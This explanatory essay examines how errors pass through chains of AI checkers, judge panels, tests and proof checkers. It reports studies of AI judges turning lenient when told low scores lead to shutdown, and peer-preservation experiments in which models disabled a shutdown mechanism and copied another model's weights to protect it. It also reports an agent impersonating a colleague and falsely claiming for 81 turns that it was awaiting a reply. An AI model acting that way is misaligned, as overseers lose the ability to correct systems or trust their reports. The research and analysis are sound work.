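| Bad applicants accepted everywhere | 10 | almost none |
| Good applicants refused at least once | 198 | about 950 |
| Good applicants refused everywhere | 198 | almost none |

The right-hand column assumes that the five checks make unrelated errors. Real checks often share errors, so the true figures would fall in between.

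When five organizations rely on the same check, one error can admit an impostor to all five or shut an honest applicant out of all five. If each ran its own check, many more people would run into an error, but hardly anyone would run into five. Most impostors accepted by one organization would be refused by the other four, and the organization that accepted them could reconsider if it learned of those refusals. Organizations that share a check always agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the check was right.

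The 10% miss rate applies to a single attempt. If each bad applicant can try ten times, and each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The attester would then approve about 65 of the 100 bad applicants instead of 10. To still approve only about 10, it would need a miss rate of about 1% per attempt.

Allowing one more attempt is easier to defend. On the same assumptions, a second attempt cuts the number of good applicants refused from 198 to about 4 and raises the number of bad applicants approved from 10 to 19. Further attempts help almost only bad applicants.

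Attempts are rarely independent in practice. Software that recognizes a particular forgery will probably reject it every time. But an applicant who learns from each refusal, or who switches to another stolen identity as the man at ABN AMRO could, may do better than 65%. A relying party therefore needs to know how many attempts the attester allows, as well as the error rate per attempt.

### When a checker helps and when it does harm

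The five organizations added no errors because they made no judgments. A verdict that people only pass along is as reliable at the end of the chain as it was at the start. Errors build up when each step does something new, for example when one AI system extracts figures from a company's accounts, another calculates ratios and a third writes a credit report. If each step is right 95% of the time, failures are independent and any failure spoils the result, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

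The obvious remedy is to check every step. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes an imperfect checker with four rates:

- The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong steps that it flags.
- The repair rate *r* is the share of those flagged errors that the system then corrects.
- The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of correct steps that it flags.
- The breakage rate *b* is the share of false alarms that lead the system to damage correct work.

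If a step is right with probability *p* before the check, the probability that it is right afterwards is

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The first part covers steps that were right and stayed right, and the second covers errors that the checker caught and the system repaired. Without a checker the probability is simply *p*. The checker therefore helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

In other words, the checker has to lead to more repairs than damage. The table applies this to 10,000 steps, 9,500 of which start out correct. It assumes that the system repairs 75% of the errors the checker catches and that half of all false alarms damage correct work.

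| Checker | Errors repaired | Correct steps damaged | Chance that ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Catches 20%, no false alarms | 75 | 0 | 65% |
| Catches 20%, false alarms on 2% | 75 | 95 | 59% |
| Catches 20%, false alarms on 10% | 75 | 475 | 39% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms on 2% | 300 | 95 | 74% |

Even a 2% false-alarm rate matters when there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one. The problem grows as the work improves. If 99% of steps were right, the checker in the third row would repair 15 errors and damage 99 correct steps. A company that upgrades the model doing the work but keeps the old checker may find that the checker now adds more errors than it fixes.

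Dastidar measured most of these rates in an AI business analyst sold by the author's company, Leni. The product edited spreadsheets, separate software recalculated the formulas, and a small model, the checker, compared the results with the instructions. In 397 tasks, the checker flagged eight spreadsheets, all of which were wrong, and the system repaired six. The checker confirmed the other 389, but 32 of those were also wrong, so it missed four out of five wrong spreadsheets.

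A confirmation from this checker added very little assurance, since about 90% of the spreadsheets were right before the check and 92% of the confirmed ones were right. Still, the checker probably did more good than harm. It raised no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets, so its true false-alarm rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. Even if it had ruined 1% of the correct spreadsheets, the six repairs would have outweighed the loss.

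Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes a checker that used fixed rules to inspect what one AI agent passed to the next, and stopped the work if something broke a rule. Elina tested it on six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims, and first reported that it improved all six. A later review of all 94 halts found that 35 had stopped correct work. If those halts count as failures, four of the six workflows scored worse with the checker than without it.

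The original result was partly due to a grading error. Three of the scoring programs gave credit for any early halt, even if the checker had found no real defect. In hospital triage, 17 of the 22 halts were false alarms. Across the six workflows, eight false alarms came from treating a legitimately empty answer, such as the allergy list of a patient with none, as missing information. Elina withdrew the claim and published the corrected figures.

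Counting every false alarm as failed work is a harsh assumption. If a nurse could quickly review and release a halted case, the false alarm would delay it by only a minute or so. The breakage rate depends on what happens after the alarm as well as on the checker.

### What later steps do with an error

An agent in a chain may reject, revise or adopt an error it receives, as Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. Multiplying success rates leaves this out, because it assumes that an error always survives unless a checker catches it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) expresses a chain's overall effect on factual errors as an amplification factor, which is below one if the errors shrink along the chain and above one if they grow. A score for the final answer can't distinguish a chain that made no errors from one that made some and corrected them. Yu and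 colleagues therefore run the same question with and without a planted error and compare what each agent receives and produces.

Some chains of AI agents correct very few errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports a test of six software frameworks for running teams of agents. In five of them, a planted error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams with a designated reviewer or quality-control role. The test measured how far a planted error spreads, not how often agents make errors.

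The agents often have the evidence they need to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labeled the runs, so these figures depend partly on its judgment. They also don't measure how often agents recover, because every run in the sample had failed.

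Wang and colleagues describe another test in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### The pull of an earlier verdict

Even an agent whose job is to check may accept an earlier mistake. People's estimates tend to drift toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

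In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI judges. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some prompts the researchers added that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark. They attempted 192,000 judgments and got about 185,000 usable scores. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included an earlier score.

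The size of the effect varied a lot. The average score Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. One of the Llama models showed no clear change. Scores for code reviews dropped by only 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.34 for factual answers, so the result is weaker evidence about AI code reviewers than about other judges. The models tested are also old by now.

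All the earlier scores in that experiment were failing grades, whereas a trust chain usually passes on approvals. A second experiment is closer to the case where a later checker should overturn a wrong verdict. It used messages from a system that screens marketing campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had misclassified 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 classified them again. It corrected 48 when it did not see the old label and 25 when it did. Kapetanovic and colleagues report this as a 48% drop in corrections, but GPT-4.1 failed to correct most of the errors either way.

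The researchers also showed GPT-4.1 wrong labels for 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167, or about 10%.

These tests make following an earlier verdict look worse than it would usually be, because the verdicts were random or wrong by design. If the first attester is right 99% of the time, a second attester that gives the first verdict some weight will make fewer mistakes than one that ignores it. But the relying party then has less evidence than two independent opinions would provide. In the opening example, a second checker that could catch 2 of the 10 bad approvals on its own might catch only 1 after seeing that the first had approved them.

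Warning the model to ignore earlier verdicts removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but did not reduce the shift in a separate test on one of the graded texts. Asking the model to reason step by step made that shift larger. The simpler solution is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt and compare the two verdicts afterwards.

### Errors that become harder to find

Hiding the earlier verdict from a reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the evidence either. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four AI agents to analyze company accounts. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst did calculations with them, a writer produced a report from the results and a reviewer checked it. Each later agent saw only what the previous one had written, so the reviewer had no access to the accounts and could check only whether the report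 was consistent with itself.

One of their examples starts with a cost of $71.2 billion that should have been $63.1 billion. The analyst uses it to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer describes "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer praises the reasoning. Anyone with the accounts could correct the first number in seconds, but to find the error in the finished report, they would have to work out which number the phrase was based on.

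Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong figures after the first step and tested how many of them an AI judge could detect at each stage without seeing the accounts. They also tested a program that compared the figures with the correct ones.

| Stage | AI judge without the accounts | Program with the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
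| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the right-hand column, even a program that had the correct figures found only about two-thirds of the errors in the final report. The planted errors changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40%, and smaller errors could be harder to spot.

Singh and Pawar then placed automatic checks between the agents, and only 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report. With a check only at the end, 58.4% remained, compared with 60.7% with no check. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no agent came after the end check to correct the errors it detected, so it had little chance of reducing the number that remained. A fairer comparison would have sent the flagged report back for correction.

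They also report that 24.6% of errors escaped the first check, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third. The last figure probably makes late checks look worse than they are, because it seems to count all 346 errors, although only about a quarter were still in the text by then. If so, the third check caught 10.7% of all the errors, but more than four in ten of those that remained. The first check was still the most valuable, because it examined raw numbers before other agents had built on them.

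In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the wrong figure was removed but never replaced with the right one, which left gaps in the report. That is a low repair rate in Dastidar's terms, though a gap may be safer than a wrong number because readers can see that something is missing.

Singh and Pawar could put a check at every handoff because they ran the whole chain, but a landlord can't add one inside a bank. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between different organizations' agents can produce failures that no single organization's controls can address. The organizations could agree on shared rules, such as requiring each attestation to include the evidence behind it, though on the open internet there may be nobody to make such an agreement with.

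### From a score to a badge

Attesters usually pass on less information than they have. In the earlier example of a bank's face-matching software, an honest applicant scored 95 and an impostor scored 81. The bank's threshold was 75, so it accepted both, and a landlord would see the same verified status on both accounts. If he had seen the scores, he might have asked the second applicant for another document.

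*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) calls the most serious version of this "semantic laundering". A weakly supported claim passes through a trusted tool or model and comes out looking well supported, although nobody has added an observation or a valid inference. When the bank records a doubtful match as "identity verified", the evidence is no stronger than before, but the next reader cannot see the doubt.

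A certificate may also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who believed the system was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19 on average) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterward, the system's performance mattered much more than the certificate. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations, which reduced their trust.

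The certificate also helped people follow the system's advice when it was correct, especially if the system was unreliable overall. So the small drop in vigilance beforehand did not simply lead to worse decisions.

Whether people trust a badge may depend on who issued it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Similarly, a SOC 2 report is persuasive partly because a licensed accountant signed it.

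The experiment with 644 people is reassuring mainly for people who use the certified system themselves, since experience can correct a first impression. The landlord has no such experience and may never find out whether the bank's approval was right, so his first impression is likely to last.

Even when an attester gives a simple yes or no, the relying party can still have checks to do. During the pandemic, EU countries issued COVID certificates with a signed code. A restaurant had to scan the code and then compare the name on the certificate with the guest's ID. Dabrowski, Ponticello and colleagues report in *Investigating Verification Behavior and Perceptions of Visual Digital Certificates* that people often did these checks incorrectly or incompletely. A guest could then get in with someone else's certificate.

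### When approvals become training data

An attester's mistakes can also affect its successor. If the company in the opening example trains a new model on its old decisions, approved applicants become good examples and refused ones become bad examples. The 10 bad applicants among the 9,712 approvals look negligible, but they are the ones the old model failed to catch. The refusals are a bigger problem, because 198 of the 288 "bad" examples are people who should have passed. A model that learns these labels well will keep refusing people like them, and it will appear accurate if the company tests it against other old decisions.

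*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes a similar loop, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own output after a verifier filters it. The filtering adds outside knowledge, so the model can improve at first. In one experiment, a model learned from only 500 images of handwritten digits, then trained on its own filtered images for 40 rounds. By the end, its images looked about as good as those of a model trained on the full collection.

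However, the paper proves that, under its assumptions, the model eventually converges on what the verifier takes to be correct, including the verifier's mistakes. A stricter filter changes only how fast this happens. A company that saw several rounds of improvement could easily conclude that the loop was working. To detect the verifier's mistakes, it would need correct answers from another source. For the attester in the opening example, that would mean investigating a random sample of both approvals and refusals before using them as training data.

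## Does adding more AI checkers help?

A company that doubts its AI attester can have a second AI system check every verdict, or put each case to a panel of nine and follow the majority. The company hopes that when one checker makes a mistake, the others will rarely make the same one.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed when adding judges makes a majority verdict more reliable. His jury theorem applies to questions with one right and one wrong answer, where the judges err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of members) is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right verdict about 90% of the time, and nine do so 98% of the time.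 If each is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

Judges are independent when one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Judges who never communicate can still fail to be independent, because the same causes can affect them all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Jurors in separate rooms, for example, have still heard the same witnesses. If a convincing witness lied, most of the jurors will probably be wrong, and a bigger jury would make the wrong verdict more likely. *Jury Theorems* therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but finds it reasonable to make the more modest claim that larger groups do better.

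AI judges also have a lot in common, including much of their training text. Hiding the first verdict keeps a second checker from anchoring on it, but the second may still misread the case in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that this happens a lot.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Statisticians describe shared errors by φ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. A panel of *k* judges then provides about as much information as this many independent ones:

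k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error. With k independent judges, mistakes tend to cancel out, and the variance falls to 1/k of a single judge's. Shared mistakes don't cancel, so they make the variance larger than that by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. For nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.391, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

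In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli repeated the test on another collection of sentences and on two other tasks, with 1,000 items each time.

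| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of such items.

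The correct answers in the first three tasks are debatable. One hundred people labeled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct, though the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. A model that chose a defensible minority reading was marked wrong, and if the models interpret "contradiction" a little more broadly than most people do, they were all marked wrong on the same items. This can't explain the whole result, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on the chatbot answers, which had fixed correct choices.

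The comparison with the best single judge is also a bit unfair to the panel, because a company has to know the right answers to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main test, so a company that picked one at random would usually have done worse than the panel's 72.0%. A panel can still be useful when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI labeling of products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they outperformed each one alone.

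Making the panel bigger does very little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same kinds of language tasks and still got only about two effective votes. Choosing the members carefully helped more. In panels of five or seven, the most accurate judges never formed the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with less accurate judges that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, and a company would need cases with known answers to find the right replacements.

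### Better judges can be more alike

The number of effective votes is a poor guide to a panel's accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The average correlation between these judges was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 effective votes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and just 1.41 effective votes. But on the 400 pairs of responses that allowed a direct comparison, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten judges (counting ties as errors).

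The leading models made few mistakes, but they shared many of them. Using models from different companies barely helped, because their mistakes were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. Mixing leading and small models raised the effective number to 3.83 but lowered accuracy to 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that the mixed panel was the most accurate, but that was true only in their other comparison, which used a set of safety questions.

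*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by stronger models failed in less similar ways, so greater capability doesn't always make errors more alike. A developer can't tell from the models' general ability how much a second checker will help.

An AI judge that is built differently can still make the same mistakes as the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. They took each decision model's most confident errors and checked whether three language models had made them too. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on one decision model's errors and 86.5% on the other's. If the errors were independent,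 the language models would have given the same wrong answer about half the time.

Some of these may count as errors only under the human raters' conventions, which the judges' instructions may have left out. And one of the decision models is an adapted language model, so its design isn't entirely new. Still, a company that used the decision model first and sent uncertain cases to a language model would have gained little accuracy. Even with the cutoff chosen in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. But the company would often have saved a lot of money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much.

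Asking the same model several times is the weakest kind of second opinion. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by one of the Qwen models. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes provide only as much information as 1.05 independent votes.

### What a second check catches

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad cases, and a case passes only if neither objects. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation φ, the joint miss rate is

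m² + φm(1 − m)

With φ at 0.391, this is 0.01 + 0.391 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. Out of 100 bad cases, the first checker misses 10, and the second catches five or six of those instead of nine. The 0.391 comes from Kohli's language task and is used here only as an illustration. Two identity checks or code reviewers may have a very different correlation.

Each additional checker helps less than the last. *When the Judge Changes* used a standard statistical model of correlated votes that predicted the accuracy of real AI juries to within two percentage points. Under that model, a third checker would lower the joint miss rate from 4.5% to 2.7%, and it would take seven checkers to match two independent ones. Seven checkers would also wrongly refuse about 6% of good cases, if each alone wrongly refuses 2% and the correlation is the same.

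*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) directly measured whether models miss the same errors. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements, then asked three small models to accept or reject the altered statements from memory. The models' misses had a correlation of 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. These figures cover the alterations that a stronger model could detect.

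| Alteration | False claims all three accepted | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 15.9% | about 5% |
| Name | 3.1% | about 0.2% |

A common precaution is to send a case to a human when the AI judges disagree. None of the claims in the middle column would reach a human this way, because the judges agreed on them.

### Giving the checkers different evidence

Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a trusted text to check each claim against, and the share of false claims that all three accepted fell to zero for both kinds of alteration. The panel was no more varied than before, so the improvement came from the added evidence. This was close to a best case, since each text directly contradicted the altered claim. When a simple search program had to find the texts for a set of scientific claims, the majority's false acceptances still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share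 of true claims the panel accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

Reference texts can also distract a judge. In another test, the panel judged 300 false claims that contradicted themselves. It wrongly accepted four when it worked from memory and 42 when it judged every claim against a reference text.

For a bank, this suggests that a second face-matching program is a poor investment if it receives the same two pictures. A doctored selfie that matches the passport photograph closely enough to pass one program will probably pass another. Reading the passport's chip, or checking whether the same phone has opened other accounts, gives the bank evidence that a fake picture doesn't affect. Physical inspection goes further, because a clerk who handles the passport and sees the applicant in person doesn't depend on images that the applicant's software may have produced. A visit to a company's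 address can also show that there is no shop there, however convincing the photographs are. Both kinds of inspection are slow and expensive, and the clerk can still miss a good forgery.

Human experts share errors as well. Kohli estimates that ten of the people who labeled the sentences were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favors the people, because their majority answer served as the ground truth, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. They also weren't specialists. An expert adds most by knowing something the models don't, as the teacher in Lowell did when she recognized that her students' scores made no sense, and much less by reading the same file as the AI with its verdict on the first page.

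### Tests that run the code

Running code provides evidence that most attestations lack. An executable test gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected answer. A reviewer may be impressed by tidy code that adds up an invoice wrongly, but the code will fail a test that contains the correct total.

Increasingly, the AI system that wrote the code also supplies that total. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and asked the same models to write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults. When the model had the faulty program in the same conversation, its tests caught about 14%. The model apparently tended to assume that the code's behavior was correct, so its tests confirmed the mistake.

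Writing more tests didn't solve this, and neither did telling the model to reason step by step. Some prompts produced many more tests, and the tests ran nearly every line of code in every version of the experiment, but those written from the description alone still caught the most faults. The rates were low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues kept the faults that were hardest to detect, and most of the models they used were small or old. As a remedy, a developer can easily have the tests written in a fresh session that contains the task but not the code. However, if the model misunderstands the task in the same way in both sessions, the code and the tests will still agree.

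Tests written by people have gaps too. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of AI-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects. Some of these versions passed the project's own tests but were still wrong. A passed test is good evidence about the inputs it covers, and a relying party would want to know who chose those inputs.

### What a proof checker confirms

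A formal proof can cover every possible input. A model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel is about as independent as a second checker can be. It doesn't learn from examples or judge how convincing an argument sounds, so there is no reason to expect it to share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof.

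Software around the kernel has occasionally accepted a bad proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that could make older versions of Lean report success for a proof the kernel had not properly verified. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

The larger problem is that the kernel can't check whether the theorem states what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a well-known theorem that certain functions have a point at least as high as every other. Changing the order of two phrases turns it into the claim that for every point there is one at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version.

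Such mistakes also occur in published material. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants and found 398 cases with machine-checkable defects, such as statements that were false or whose assumptions could never hold, though some are copies of the same problem. Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean calculates 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without warning. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents sometimes produced valid proofs of weaker theorems than intended, for example by assuming something they should have proved.

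Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. For one theorem about Brownian motion, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *LeanReviewBench* that a tool for selecting the relevant parts reduced 227 connected definitions and results to 14 that needed review. The comparison can still be difficult, because a condition may be missing from a definition in another file. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the formal version of one of its recent mathematical manuscripts omits the manuscript's requirement that an object be two-dimensional.

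If an AI system does the comparison, the problem of shared errors returns. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 cases from 18 Lean projects. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time about whether the formal statement matched the original. Always answering "no match" would have been right 56% of the time. The ground-truth labels came largely from another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and a person reviewed only the cases it was uncertain about. GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore have received credit for mistakes that the two models share.

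## Could an AI attester shade its verdicts on purpose?

An AI attester could detect a fault and approve the subject anyway because of what the verdict will lead to. For example, a judge might pass an unsafe model to keep that model from being shut down, or a code reviewer might approve whatever keeps its own ratings high. This differs from a shared blind spot, where two models pass the same faulty proof because neither notices the fault. "On purpose" here means only that the verdict depends on the consequences the system expects, which doesn't require feelings or a conscious plan.

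### Why a motive can be worse than a mistake

Suppose a firm has 10,000 code changes to review, and 50 of them contain a serious security weakness. One AI reviewer gives a wrong verdict at random on 1% of changes. It makes about 100 mistakes, but probably lets no more than one serious weakness through. Another reviewer judges every ordinary change correctly and approves all 50 dangerous ones. Its accuracy is 99.5%, compared with 99% for the first, so a firm that looks only at overall accuracy will choose the more dangerous reviewer.

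Checking a random sample may not help, because more than a third of the time a sample of 200 changes would contain none of the 50 dangerous ones, and the worse reviewer would look perfect. The firm could measure errors on dangerous changes separately, for example by planting known weaknesses, but this works only if the reviewer can't tell a planted case from a real one.

An honest reviewer's errors may also cluster on dangerous cases, because serious weaknesses are often the hardest to see, so the pattern doesn't prove a motive. But an honest reviewer improves with better evidence, as the small models in Zhou and Lin's experiment did when they could consult a trusted text, while a reviewer that has already found the weakness and is hiding it does not.

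### Three explanations for one lenient verdict

If an AI judge labels an unsafe answer safe after reading that low scores lead to a model's shutdown, it may be showing a bias without pursuing any aim. The added sentence may change the verdict much as the order of answers can, and a sentence about the weather might have the same effect. Self-preference could also be an unintended bias, if a model simply gives higher marks to a familiar style.

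The leniency may instead be a habit that training rewarded. Perhaps human raters liked generous marks in serious-sounding reviews, and the judge learned to be generous whenever a prompt sounds serious. It would then be lenient even when that harmed the model under review.

Or the judge may predict the result of each verdict and choose the one whose result it prefers. A single lenient verdict fits all three explanations, but under each one the judge would respond differently when researchers change the situation.

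| What the researchers change | Bias with no aim | Habit from training | Verdict chosen for its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace the shutdown sentence with an irrelevant one | Leniency may well remain | Leniency fades, unless the new sentence also sounds serious | Leniency disappears |
| They write that high scores lead to shutdown | Leniency remains | Leniency remains | The judge becomes stricter |
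| They change what the judge believes about the outcome but keep the prompt the same | No change | No change | Verdicts follow the belief |
| They write that nobody is monitoring the judge | Little change | Little change | Leniency may increase |

Real models won't fit these columns neatly. A model could have learned a separate habit for each situation, and enough such habits would look like a choice. That explanation becomes less plausible if the verdicts still change with the consequences in situations unlike anything in training.

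### Telling a judge what a low score will do

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges respond to information about consequences. They used the same 1,520 answers throughout the experiment. Some were safe and helpful, some were refusals, some were openly harmful, and others were borderline, such as a chemistry answer that left out the safety warnings.

Three models judged each answer under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. The other three each added a note that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

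On the two sets of safety questions, the largest change came from a DeepSeek model judging borderline answers. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt, 30.8% with the shutdown note, 26.0% with the retraining note and 23.3% with the note about release to millions of users. In one passage, Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to 23.3% to the threat of shutdown, but their detailed results show that it came with the note about release.

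A judge trying to protect the other model should have been most lenient when the threat was permanent shutdown, yet the note about shutdown had the smallest effect. A judge weighing the consequences would also have had reason to be stricter before an unsafe model reached millions of people, and Gupta and colleagues had predicted stricter verdicts in that condition. They suggest that any mention of consequences may trigger a habit of avoiding conflict that the judges learned in training. A bias with no aim is just as plausible, because the study didn't test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence.

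The shutdown note sometimes made verdicts harsher, whereas a protective judge would be more lenient. On a third set of questions, about ordinary topics, DeepSeek-V3 labeled 55% of refusals unsafe with the neutral prompt and 66% with the shutdown note, even though a refusal contains nothing harmful.

The claim that leniency is widespread rests on 72 comparisons across the two sets of safety questions. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 went in the lenient direction, but they include comparisons in which nothing changed. In their published tables, the share of answers labeled unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, so the total by their method should be 56. Decreases still outnumber increases by almost three to one, but 30 of the 46 decreases came from one set of questions. On the other set, the share fell in 16 comparisons and rose in 13.

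The comparisons also weren't independent, because all three notes were compared with the same neutral run. A judge that happened to be unusually strict in that run would look lenient in all three.

The average effect also seems smaller than the paper reports. The paper gives average drops of 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the note, but its detailed results average 2.2 points for retraining, 1.3 for shutdown and 1.2 for release. Part of the drop was an improvement, because the judges also labeled fewer safe answers unsafe. The notes had roughly the same effect as slightly lowering the threshold for approval.

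One of the judges wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people who monitor a judge's reasoning can't detect this bias. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should occasionally appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A count of zero may mean that the search didn't work. If the count is right, an unintentional bias would also produce it.

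All three judges were models anyone can download, and none was a leading commercial model. The experiment is reasonable evidence that developers should keep irrelevant information about stakes out of a judge's prompt, but weak evidence that judges try to protect other models.

### Grading a colleague that faces shutdown

Research on "peer preservation", a model's resistance to the shutdown of another model, provides better evidence of verdicts chosen for their consequences. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by Potter and colleagues, a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Seven models each had to evaluate another AI system or manage its files for a fictional company. If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other system down. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown.

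*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication of the experiments, describes the tasks in more detail. In one, the model graded a year of financial results that showed steady losses. Under the company's guidelines, these results earned a C, which triggered the other system's shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the other system's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. The model also learned how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 when the other system had been a good colleague and 2.1 when it had been a bad one.

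All seven models at least sometimes protected the other system, even when it had been a bad colleague, though they did so more for good colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good colleague in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other system's weights, the numbers that make up a model, to another server in up to 97% of trials. These figures concern sabotage, so they don't measure how often a model inflated a grade.

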